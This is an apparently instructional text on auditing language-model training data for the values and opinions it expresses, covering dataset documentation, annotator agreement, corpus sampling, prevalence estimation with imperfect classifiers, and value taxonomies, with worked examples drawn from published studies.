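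The dataset repositories Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support the Croissant metadata format. The machine learning conference NeurIPS made the format's responsible-AI fields compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026. An auditor can therefore easily check that an entry exists, but the entry may still be vague or wrong.

### Filling in a datasheet for one country's values

Suppose a developer wants a model to learn the values of Portuguese adults, and collects 30 million pages from sites with .pt addresses in Common Crawl's archive. An honest datasheet could contain these composition entries:

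| Topic of the question | The developer's entry | What the auditor learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of instance | Web pages, including news, blogs, forums and shops | The kinds of text | The share of each kind |
| Number | 30 million | The size of the corpus | How often the model saw each page |
| Representativeness | Yes: the mix of topics matches all .pt pages in the archive | The corpus resembles the crawl | Whether it resembles Portuguese adults |
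| Errors and redundancy | About a tenth of the pages are near-copies | Some texts count more than once | Whether the copies favour one opinion |
| Offensive content | Yes, mainly in comment sections | Insults and threats occur | How common they are |
| Subpopulations | None identified | The developer has no data on authors | Who wrote the text |
| Sensitive data | Yes: some pages reveal the writer's religion or politics | Some writers reveal their views | How many hold each view |

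The entry on representativeness is true but could easily mislead. A reader who sees "yes" may think the corpus represents the Portuguese, when the developer only compared some web pages with other web pages. Comparing the opinions in the corpus with a survey of Portuguese adults would address the developer's aim, but the template doesn't require it.

A data statement would also include which variety of Portuguese the text is in. This would matter a great deal if the developer had collected all pages in Portuguese instead of only .pt sites, because Brazil has about 20 times as many people as Portugal.

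Some of the most useful answers for this audit are to questions outside the composition group. The answer to one collection question distinguishes when the makers gathered the data from when people wrote it, so an auditor can tell which years' surveys would make a fair comparison. The preprocessing questions cover the filters and whether the developer kept the unfiltered text. If the developer kept it, an auditor can measure how the filters changed the mix of opinions without rebuilding the corpus the way Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4.

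### ISO/IEC 5259 and representativeness

The ISO/IEC 5259 series sets international standards for the quality of data used in machine learning. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), has clauses on representativeness, balance, diversity and similarity. The standard is sold commercially, so anyone who wants to check a claim against its exact wording has to buy it.

Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, explain how the measures in this series and an older one work. Most are ratios,

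$$X = \frac{A}{B}$$

where $B$ is the number of items to which a requirement applies and $A$ is the number that meet it. A ratio like this could give the share of pages with a named author, for instance. Another measure, "Distribution of data values", is closer to what an audit of values needs, because it compares the entries in one column of a table with a reference distribution.

A web corpus has no column for the writer's age or view of the death penalty until somebody labels the pages. *Data Quality Assessment* (2024) notes that summary statistics are often enough for the reference data, so an auditor could compare a Portuguese corpus with a survey's published percentages, without the individual answers.

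Jung and colleagues say that the standards leave too much open, so organisations hardly use them. For example, the standards define syntactic accuracy as the share of entries that are syntactically accurate, but give no method for deciding which ones are. The researchers wrote software that learns such details from clean reference data for 20 of the measures. They also note that the EU's AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative", so companies increasingly need measures they can calculate.

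### What makers leave out

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) checked the pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories, for information based largely on the datasheet questions. Very few of the datasets had more than half of it. Most pages described the items in the dataset (92%) and the tasks people had already used the data for (95%). Only 19% gave the collection period, and 8% had any information on who collected the data. Of the 38 datasets that the paper classified as relating to people, two had information about consent.

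These figures probably understate what the makers disclosed, because the researchers read only the download pages and not the datasets' papers. But they classified just 4 of the 25 Hugging Face datasets as relating to people, before that repository expanded into pictures and audio. Gebru and colleagues' broader definition would have included more datasets, and the share with information on consent might have been even lower.

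Links to papers that used the dataset appeared on 92% of the Hugging Face pages and all of the UC Irvine repository's pages, but on none of the Kaggle or OpenML pages. Rondina and colleagues attribute such gaps to whether a repository's form has a field for the information, so adding a field may improve documentation more than publishing another template.

Papers about datasets are more complete. Arda and colleagues looked for the 30 Croissant fields in 602 of them, mostly about popular datasets, and found an average of 64% of the fields in each paper. Nearly all the papers gave a name, description and creator, and over 90% discussed limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the collection period. These figures rely heavily on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the language model that extracted the entries. People checked its work on only 102 of the papers. In those, the average was 72%, and the responsible-AI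 fields were empty three times as often as the basic ones.

The gaps exist partly because documentation takes effort, according to a literature review in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025). Automatic extraction could help at the scale of Hugging Face, which has over 500,000 public datasets and gained more than 32,000 a month in 2025. Arda and colleagues tested 24 extraction systems. The best gave the whole paper to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, and asked for all 30 fields at once. Four designs that split the work into several steps did worse with the same underlying models.

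All the systems had the most trouble with long responsible-AI fields, where the relevant facts are scattered across a paper. They also had to leave a field empty when the paper lacked the information, because a plausible guess would be worse for an auditor than a gap. Human readers also had trouble, and agreed on who had published a dataset slightly less often than chance would predict, because some chose the host, others the conference and others the authors' employer.

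Extraction of this kind can't recover anything the makers never wrote down. It also removes the benefit Gebru and colleagues cared about most, which is that people reconsider their plans while answering the questions.

Good documentation does exist. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025) examines ten datasheets and ten model cards, which are similar documents about models, all chosen as strong examples. They contain plenty of information about intended uses and limitations, along with repetition and uneven detail.

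### Complete documentation of a poor dataset

A datasheet can be complete even when the dataset is bad. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, argue that datasheets describe data but provide no way to assess it, because their questions are open-ended and have no criteria for a good answer. Conference checklists, by contrast, typically allow only "yes", "no" or "not applicable", which can't adequately describe a dataset that people and a language model labelled together. Reviewers who don't speak a dataset's language may resort to judging the dataset by its size.

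DataRubrics, a proposed rubric, scores a dataset on ten dimensions, including its sources, annotators, quality checks and originality. People or language models can do the scoring. Scoring would discourage vague answers and make the results easier to compare.

But the scorers work from the dataset makers' own papers, so a confident false statement could earn a good score. The dimensions also cover quality in general, so a corpus of carefully sourced, well-checked essays by members of one political party could do well on all of them. An auditor would still have to find out which party's values the corpus represents.

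### Kappa

Documentation of labelled data often reports how well the annotators agreed. The simplest measure is the percentage of items they labelled the same way, but this can overstate their consistency. Suppose two people label the same 100 passages. Each calls 90 mild and 10 severe, and they agree on 84. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 82, because $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$.

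Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. In the example, kappa is $(0.84 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or 0.11. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A common rule of thumb classes values up to 0.2 as slight agreement.

The low kappa in the example reflects a real problem, because the two people each found ten severe passages but agreed on only two. But kappa tends to be low whenever one label dominates, because chance agreement is then high, so it is best to read it together with the raw agreement on each label.

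### The audit of safety datasets by language

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, August 2026) shows how the documentation of a whole collection can mislead readers about its parts. The audit covers 20 datasets that developers use to train or test models on harmful content. The researchers assessed the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of these datasets separately, which gave them 25 "slices". For each slice, they filled in 31 fields and checked the claims against the methods section of the dataset's paper, the repository and, where possible, the released files. Only one person assessed each slice, although the whole team reviewed the doubtful ones.

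Several claims about whole collections failed this check:

- **Translation quality.** UbuntuGuard, a dataset in ten African languages, scores its machine translations and has a threshold of 70 for acceptable quality. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.3, but the Hausa ones scored 66.4, and its makers released them anyway.
- **Size.** The paper on TukaBench describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the released files contain 300.
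- **Independence.** Four Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets under different labels, so a developer who tests a model on two of them may be using some of the same text twice.
- **Agreement.** Only 6 of the 25 slices had a published agreement figure for that language's own labels.

Hausa, which has the least data of the three languages, had the worst problems with translation and access. But the lowest agreement was in Swahili, with a kappa of 0.13 for the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH. Yet Onuoha and colleagues consider this dataset one of the most careful in the audit. It has a full data statement, and local fact-checkers both collected and labelled the passages.

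Maronikolakis and colleagues did not conceal this. The main text of their paper gives a kappa of 0.23 for the whole collection, and an appendix has the figures for each country. The middle column below follows from the other two:

| | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 85.9% | 85% | 0.08 |
| Germany | 68.2% | 51% | 0.35 |
| India | 39.6% | 32% | 0.11 |
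| Kenya | 58.1% | 52% | 0.13 |
| All four | 63.0% | 52% | 0.23 |

Brazil and India did even worse than Kenya, but the audit did not cover their languages. The figure for the whole collection is higher than those for three of the four countries and higher than the four-country average of 0.17, although each country supplied 2,500 of the passages that a second annotator checked.

The reason is that the countries have different mixes of labels. About 93% of the Brazilian passages have the mildest label, "derogatory", compared with 44% of the Indian ones. If annotators had guessed at random in proportion to their own country's mix, kappa would be about zero within each country. It would still be above zero for the whole collection, because Brazilian annotators would often agree on "derogatory" and Indian annotators would choose it less. A pooled kappa therefore partly reflects differences between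 countries that are unrelated to how well annotators judge individual passages.

The Kenyan figure is itself an average across categories with very different levels of agreement. The annotators agreed on 57% of the passages labelled "dangerous" (speech likely to trigger harm), far more than in the other countries, but on only 12% of those labelled "exclusionary" (speech that calls for or implies excluding a group). Onuoha and colleagues treat the Kenyan part as their Swahili slice, but only 8% of its passages are entirely in Swahili. About half are in English and the rest mix the two, so the Kenyan figure doesn't show how well the annotators agreed on Swahili.

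The annotators may have disagreed because XTREMESPEECH has no neutral passages, so they had to judge only how extreme each one was, which is harder than telling abuse from ordinary talk. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories, which the researchers meant to work across four countries and which may not match distinctions Kenyans make.

Kenya's two annotators also disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, two large ethnic groups then in power, were minorities. One thought they were, because the other groups so often line up against them. The annotators settled this by adding a label for large ethnic groups. The dispute was about whom the passages targeted, not how extreme they were, but it shows how much the labels can depend on two people's outlook.

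Annotator agreement figures can be missing for reasons other than carelessness. Measuring agreement on abusive text means showing it to more people, and the makers of at least one dataset limited this to protect their annotators. The labels still go unchecked, and this is most likely in languages with few available annotators.

### What only the makers know

Despite these problems, the documentation is still useful to an auditor, because searching the text with corpus tools can't show why the makers collected it, what they left out or whether anyone consented.

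Maronikolakis and colleagues left neutral passages out of XTREMESPEECH to limit the fact-checkers' workload, and they warn against using the data to pretrain models for real-world tasks. Someone who scanned the files without knowing about the omission could conclude that Kenyans post only abuse. The opposite mistake is possible with one sentiment dataset in Onuoha and colleagues' audit. Its creators deleted offensive posts while collecting it, so a scan would make the people who posted look unusually polite.

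Outsiders can seldom fill in such facts later. Gebru and colleagues wrote a datasheet for a well-known set of film reviews that other researchers had made. They chose it largely because its documentation was exemplary, but they still had to mark some answers as unknown. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), which adapts the template for machine translation, notes that an expert who describes an existing dataset will rarely know much about how it was collected and preprocessed.

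Consent is the clearest case, because two people can write identical posts when only one of them has agreed to let developers use theirs.

Dataset documentation contains only the makers' own claims. In an early draft, Gebru and colleagues warn that datasheets do not prove what a dataset contains. They also acknowledge that a datasheet can create legal risks or reveal proprietary information, so companies have reasons to write little unless the law requires a summary. An auditor can check claims about content against the text itself, but claims about consent need other evidence. The datasheet template helps by asking makers to reproduce the exact wording that people agreed to.

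## Counting, searching and sampling a corpus too large to read

An auditor who has the text can go beyond the documentation, but reading C4's 365 million documents at one a minute would take a person about 700 years without a break. Software can search a whole corpus for words and patterns, but judging what each text means is usually practical only for a sample.

### Count and search

What's In My Big Data, the software that Elazar and colleagues released in 2023, has two basic operations, count and search. Count goes through every document and tallies something, such as its length or web address. To count duplicates without holding every text in memory, which would take over 800 gigabytes for C4, the software turns each text into a short code called a hash and counts the codes, since identical texts have identical hashes. Search uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain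 each word, much as a book's index lists pages.

Elazar and colleagues ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. In OSCAR, an extract of Common Crawl, a single notice about registering to log in appeared 1.8 million times. C4 had no exact duplicates because its makers had removed them, but it still had near-copies, such as phone directory pages that differed only in the number. Hashing can't detect near-copies, so the researchers found them by looking for document lengths that were suspiciously common.

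In C4, a word list flagged 0.01% of documents as toxic, while a classifier flagged 5.75%. C4's creators had already deleted documents containing words on their own list, so a second list was bound to find little. Auditing a corpus with much the same tool that filtered it will make the corpus look cleaner than it is.

The software searched for personal data using patterns typical of email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The researchers checked up to 100 matches of each type in each corpus and scaled each count by the share that were correct. They estimated that mC4-en, the English part of a multilingual version of C4, had 4 billion phone numbers. The phone pattern was right 94% of the time in RedPajama but only 9% of the time in The Stack, a collection of computer code with many other long numbers. They could not estimate how many phone numbers the pattern missed.

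### The FineWeb index

In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) made training data for a Swiss language model searchable. They indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb, and began indexing an English collection. Users can search for exact words, phrases, misspellings and combinations of terms. Most kinds of search took under 0.2 seconds on average, but searches allowing for misspellings took about 3.5 seconds in German.

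Samples can miss rare clusters of harmful text. If 1,000 pages in a corpus of 10 billion promote a particular massacre, a random sample of a million pages will probably contain none of them.

Their results also show why finding text is easier than measuring how common a view is. A search for "vaccines cause autism" returned a page claiming Japanese data had proved it, another that asked the question and answered "No", and a report of a court ruling against the claim. A search for "transtrenders", a derogatory word for people accused of pretending to be transgender, also returned the website of an investment firm called Transtrend, because the index reduces words to their stems.

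Hit counts are also unreliable. Searches for French slurs and curse words returned about 9,200 hits on average, probably because Elasticsearch, the search engine behind the index, stops counting at 10,000 by default.

### Random samples and keywords

A uniform random sample gives every document the same chance of selection. If 2% of the sampled documents endorse revenge, about 2% of the corpus does, within a margin of error that the auditor can calculate. A keyword search can't support the same estimate, because it misses endorsements that don't use the keywords, and the retrieved documents don't show how many it missed. Adding keywords finds more endorsements but also retrieves more documents that don't endorse revenge.

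An auditor still needs keywords to check whether a particular text is in the corpus, collect training examples for a classifier, or study something so rare that a random sample would contain little or none of it.

### Reservoir sampling

Drawing a uniform sample is awkward when the corpus is spread over thousands of files and nobody knows exactly how many documents there are. Taking the first 200,000 would be easy, but corpora are often sorted by source or date. Reservoir sampling solves this in one pass, while holding only the sample in memory. To draw $k$ documents:

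1. Keep the first $k$ documents.
2. When document number $i$ arrives, draw a random whole number from 1 to $i$.
3. If the number is $k$ or less, the new document replaces the one in that position. Otherwise, skip it.
4. Continue to the end of the corpus.

Suppose the corpus is five documents, A to E, and the auditor wants two:

| Document | Random number | Sample afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | none | A, B |
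| C | 2 (from 1–3) | A, C |
| D | 4 (from 1–4) | A, C |
| E | 1 (from 1–5) | E, C |

Every document has a 2/5 chance of ending up in the sample. For E this is obvious, because two of its five possible numbers let it in. C gets in with probability 2/3, survives D's arrival with probability 3/4 and survives E's with probability 4/5, and

$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{4}{5} = \frac{2}{5}$$

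Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used this method to draw 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of several other corpora before labelling their politics. They left out the parts devoted to code and mathematics, then removed documents not in English. Their percentages are therefore shares of the remaining text, and would be lower as shares of all the training data.

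### The confidence interval for a share

If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly sampled documents belongs to a category, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its share of the corpus is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If auditors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The formula for the interval doesn't include the size of the corpus, so a sample of 200,000 documents is as informative about a corpus of ten billion as about one of ten million.

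Suppose that 200 of 200,000 sampled documents, or 0.1%, belong to the category. The margin is 0.014 percentage points. Now suppose the auditor wants the same figure for documents from one country, which make up 2% of the sample:

| | Documents | In the category | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 200,000 | 200 | 0.1% | 0.086% to 0.114% |
| One country | 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% | 0.002% to 0.198% |

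The subgroup is a fiftieth of the size, so its interval is about seven times as wide ($\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$).

The simple formula is also unreliable with so few cases. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) notes that intervals of this type can be erratic in finite samples. The Wilson interval is more reliable and gives 0.04% to 0.26% for the one country. If the auditor had found no cases, the simple formula would give a margin of zero, wrongly implying certainty. In that case, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at about $3/n$, here 0.075%.

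### Sampling more of what is rare

Keywords can help an auditor estimate the size of a rare category without biasing the result, provided that every document has some chance of selection. Suppose 10,000 of a million documents contain a keyword. The auditor labels 1,000 of these and finds 300 in the category, then labels 1,000 of the others and finds one. The estimated total is 3,000 + 990, or about 0.4% of the corpus. A keyword search alone would have missed about a quarter of the category, although that estimate rests on a single document. A uniform sample of 2,000 would have contained only about eight documents in the category.

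The image-sharing platform Pinterest does something similar to measure how often users see posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is more likely to sample posts that safety models score as risky. A post with ten times the usual chance of selection then counts a tenth as much in the estimate. The system found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same amount of labelling. But in a simulation, the strongest weighting towards risky posts made the estimate less precise, with an uncertainty interval 2.9 times as wide as under moderate weighting.

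### Correcting for classifier error

The intervals so far assume that every label is right. If a classifier supplied the labels, the auditor can correct the share it flagged:

$$\text{true prevalence} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of documents outside the category that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged, so 1 minus specificity is the false-positive rate. The formula follows from the fact that flagged documents are either correct flags or false alarms:

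$$\text{flagged share} = \text{prevalence} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{prevalence})(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It often makes little difference for common categories. For example, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used a classifier that flagged 26.1% of the add-ons. The classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, and the correction raised the estimate to 26.5%.

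For rare categories, tiny differences in specificity matter enormously. Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% flags 0.1% of a corpus:

| Specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.113% |
| 99.95% | 0.063% |
| 99.9% | 0% |
| 99% | −1.1% |

A share can't be negative, so *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. Such a zero means that false alarms could account for everything the classifier flagged, though the category may still be present.

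The auditor also has to estimate the error rates from documents that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include it in the variance of the corrected estimate $\hat\theta$:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

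Here $p$ is the flagged share of $n$ documents, $q_0$ is the specificity measured on $m_0$ documents outside the category, and $q_1$ is the sensitivity measured on $m_1$ documents inside it. For the 99.95% row of the table, with 200,000 classified documents, suppose people labelled 10,000 documents outside the category and 200 inside it. The estimate is 0.063%, and its interval runs from roughly 0.005% to 0.12%. If the error rates were known exactly, the interval would run from 0.045% to 0.08%. Nearly all the extra width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so the auditor should spend most of the labelling budget on documents outside the category.

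*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines two further weaknesses of the correction, in the case of language models that grade other models' answers. When sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the correction divides by a number close to zero, which greatly magnifies small errors. Error rates can also change with the material. For one grader marking biology answers, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. An auditor who compares forums with news sites should therefore measure the classifier's errors on each.

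### Why precision doesn't carry over

A classifier's precision depends partly on how common the category is in the data. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) ran one program on share-price data to detect economic announcements. Its precision was 100% when all the dates tested had announcements, 91% when 82% of dates had one, and 18% when about 10% did.

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of a rare category than the corpus does. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) notes that researchers often keep every rare case and discard most of the others, which makes precision look too high. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) give an extreme example in *Language ID in the Wild*. Suppose 10,000 of 100 billion web pages are in a particular language. A program that identifies that language with 99% precision on balanced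 test data, 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01% will find 9,900 of those pages, along with about 10 million in other languages. In their own crawl, half the text labelled as Oromo, an East African language, consisted of English sentences that repeated the word "essay".

A test set of difficult cases also can't show how precise a classifier will be on the whole corpus, because it leaves out ordinary documents. Suppose a test set has 500 documents that endorse revenge and 500 near misses, such as novels about it. A classifier finds 80% of the endorsements and wrongly flags 5% of the near misses, for a precision of 94%. In a corpus where 0.1% of documents endorse revenge, the same error rates would give a precision of 1.6%. But most web pages are recipes, adverts and other text that nobody would mistake for an endorsement. If the classifier wrongly flags only 0.05% of the documents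 that don't endorse revenge, its precision is 62%.

The solution is to check documents from the corpus itself. If the classifier flagged 200 of 200,000 sampled documents, people can read all 200 and remove the false alarms. Finding what the classifier missed is harder. If people read 5,000 unflagged documents and find no endorsements, up to about 0.06% of the unflagged documents could be endorsements, which is large compared with the 0.1% that the classifier flagged.

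### What to count

Even with perfect labels, the answer depends on whether the auditor counts documents or tokens. The *New York Times* has the most documents in C4 of any website, but Google's patent archive has the most tokens. Elazar and colleagues found that the word list flagged 17% of documents in peS2o, a collection of academic papers, and 13.8% in OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training data. Yet OpenWebText had about 480 potentially offensive words per million tokens, and peS2o had only about 140. Academic papers are much longer, so each is more likely to contain a listed word.

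Tokens are usually the better unit for judging what a model learned from, because training sums the error over tokens. Counting documents comes closer to counting the separate statements people made. Token shares need a different confidence interval from document shares, since a few very long documents can dominate a token count. The longest document in The Pile has 28 million tokens, while the median has 361. An auditor can estimate the interval with the bootstrap, which means recalculating the share on many random resamples of the documents to see how much it varies.

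Whether to count duplicates depends on what the count is for. If a thousand sites copied one petition against the death penalty, it counts a thousand times before deduplication and once afterwards. The first figure is right for a model that trained on all the copies, and the second is better for estimating how many different texts oppose the penalty. The Pile also repeats some sources by design, including Wikipedia up to three times, and removing duplicates would undo that.

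When developers sample some sources more heavily than others, an auditor who works from the files on disk has to weight the results to match. If $w_s$ is the share of training tokens from source $s$ and $p_s$ is the category's share of that source's tokens, the category's share of training is

$$P = \sum_s w_s\, p_s$$

Suppose 2% of the tokens in forum posts endorse revenge and none in academic papers do. If forums make up 90% of the files but 50% of the training mixture, the share of tokens endorsing revenge falls from 1.8% in the files to 1% in the mixture.

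The weights can be uncertain. Ceron and colleagues put the split of computation between Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining at 90% and 10%, but the token counts that Ettinger and colleagues report imply about 98% and 2%. A category that made up 0.1% of the pretraining corpus and 1% of the midtraining corpus would have an overall share of 0.19% with the first set of weights and 0.12% with the second.

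## Labelling the values and opinions that texts express

An auditor must decide what counts as endorsing a value before measuring how many documents endorse it. This is hard because there is no agreed list of values and one text can express several. Auditors usually choose a taxonomy (a list of categories with definitions), label a sample by hand, and train or prompt a classifier to reproduce those labels. They test the classifier on labelled texts that were not used to build it, then run it on the whole corpus or a much larger sample.

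### Rules for assigning a label

Even with the same taxonomy, results depend on the rules for when a value counts as present. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) used a language model to label values, with instructions to rely only on explicit evidence. This limits guesswork but probably misses many values, since nearly half of the moral demands that Becker and colleagues found in German text were implicit.

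In *Labels have Human Values* (2026), a language model scores the importance of ten values to each item from 1 to 5, and the researchers keep the scores of 4 or more. The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used list, which includes security, tradition, benevolence and self-direction. Ten psychologists marked 3,000 of the labels, 300 for each value, as correct or wrong. This check measures precision but not recall, because the psychologists saw only values that the model had assigned.

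Labels should also record whether the writer is for or against the value. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, a human annotator labelled this, and for many values every mention was positive, but a third of the mentions of human likeness were negative. Counting mentions alone would group people who want a humanlike AI with people who object to one.

### Value Imprint

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to label the values in post-training data. The researchers built their own taxonomy by searching nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for "human value". Of 2,361 articles, they kept 120 that they considered relevant to AI, noted the main value each discussed, and grouped these values into seven categories.

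Five researchers then labelled 6,501 texts from HH, Anthropic's early preference dataset. Each text was a conversation with an assistant and received one label, for its dominant value. When all five labelled the same 200 texts, their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa), which is high for this kind of task.

| Category | Example from the paper | Share of hand labels |
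|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | A user asks where to get a flu vaccine | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | A user asks which branch of the military is largest | 30.7% |
| Duty and accountability | A user plans to rob a dentist, and the assistant objects | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | A user compares Latinos to rats, and the assistant declines to join in | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | A user with anxiety wants to feel more comfortable around people | 6.1% |
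| Well-being and peace | A user asks for the fastest way to lose ten pounds | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | A user asks how to buy a slave, and the assistant asks if they are sure | 3.1% |

The researchers used 80% of these labels to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, and the rest to test it. It was right about 80% of the time. They ran it on both answers in every HH comparison, on OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, and on Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4. People checked 500 of the results and agreed with 84% of them.

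| | HH, chosen | HH, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 169,352 | 169,352 | 19,578 | 52,002 |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of information is the dominant value in all three datasets, while values such as justice and well-being are scarce. They worry that models trained on such data will respond poorly in situations that require empathy or civic reasoning.

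### Tasks labelled as values

The two information categories dominate mostly because of what people ask chatbots to do. Someone who asks where to get a flu vaccine wants information, but labelling the request that way reveals little about the values the answer expresses. The difference between the two categories is also one of task, since the researchers separate them by how urgent and specific the request is.

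Without these two categories, 2,099 hand-labelled texts remain. Duty accounts for 29% of them, civility 24%, empathy 19%, well-being 18% and justice 10%, so empathy and well-being no longer look especially scarce. Both are also undercounted because each text gets only one label, and a kind answer to a practical question is labelled information seeking. The 6.1% therefore covers only texts in which empathy dominates, and empathy could play some part in many more.

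Some labels also describe the subject of a conversation rather than the values in the answer. One user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the answer annotators preferred suggested calling women "Wombo". Obi and colleagues give this as an example of unethical content but classified it under civility and tolerance. A dataset with more text in that category is therefore not necessarily more tolerant.

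The chosen and rejected answers in HH have almost identical shares, but this comparison can't show whether annotators cared about values or which ones they rewarded. The two texts in a pair share the same request and earlier conversation. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens of each text, so in long conversations it probably never reached the answers that differed.

### Whether classifier errors explain the scarcity

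The classifier's scores were lowest for empathy and well-being. Obi and colleagues report F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 was above 0.8 for five of the categories but only 0.63 for empathy and 0.65 for well-being. A category with a low F1 may be undercounted, overcounted or neither. The undercount is largest when every flag is correct. An F1 of 0.63 then implies a recall of 0.46, so the true share is 2.2 times the flagged share. It is equally possible that the flagged share is 2.2 times the true share.

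This hardly matters for HH, because its figures of 6.1% and 5.9% come from hand labels alone. WebGPT and Alpaca have no hand labels. The classifier was trained only on HH, and nobody measured its errors separately on the other two datasets, so the evidence of scarcity there is much weaker.

A good F1 on a test set doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of how common a category is. Justice had the highest F1, at 0.88, yet the classifier found it in 1.76% of HH texts, compared with 3.1% by hand. If the hand-labelled texts were a random sample, as the researchers say, sampling error would account for only about 0.4 percentage points of the gap. The classifier also reversed the order of the two most common categories.

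Empathy and well-being are more likely to have scored low because they overlap than because they lacked training examples, which is the explanation Obi and colleagues give. The anxious user in the table could belong in either category, and justice had the highest score despite having the fewest examples.

The paper also has no reference distribution, so "scarce" only means less common than the other categories. Most requests for a recipe or a train time have nothing to do with justice, so 3.1% could be too little or more than enough.

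### Other taxonomies and general classifiers

Obi and colleagues acknowledge that a different taxonomy could produce a different finding from the same texts. Their taxonomy is mainly Western and has no category for tradition or loyalty, so an auditor who used it would not notice the shortage of traditional replies that Zhang and colleagues found in other preference data.

One alternative is to use a framework that psychologists or philosophers have already developed. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, assembled 16 labelled datasets for four of them:

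- Moral Foundations Theory has five categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.
- Schwartz's theory has the ten values described above.
- Morality as Cooperation has seven, including family, reciprocity, deference and property.
- Common Morality has ten rules, such as not killing, not deceiving and doing one's duty.

In one study, a language model labelled text better when one prompt covered all the categories than when each category had its own prompt. On Reddit comments, using a single prompt raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. The gain seems to come from relationships between categories, because separate prompts worked about as well once they included the labels for the other categories. The study mostly used GPT-4o-mini, which is long out of date.

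Models trained for the task did best on the kinds of text in their training data, while prompting usually did better on new kinds. This favours prompting for a web corpus, which mixes many kinds of text. But scores were often low. On American arguments labelled with Schwartz's values, the best method had an average F1 of 0.44.

Values also overlap, which makes them harder to label. Chen and colleagues ran their classifier on the questionnaire that psychologists use to measure Schwartz's values, and it assigned more than one value to 17 of the 40 items. Each item was meant to measure a single value, so the values in ordinary web pages are likely to overlap even more. Allowing several labels per text handles this better than forcing a choice, although the labels' shares then add up to more than 100%.

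Two features of these methods could mislead an auditor. MoVa scores only whether a value is relevant, so an essay against obeying authority gets the same label as one in favour. On a set of ethnographic texts where most categories were rare, the researchers set each category's threshold so that the top 5% of texts passed. This is a reasonable way to compare classifiers, but an audit that used it would put the prevalence of every category at 5%.

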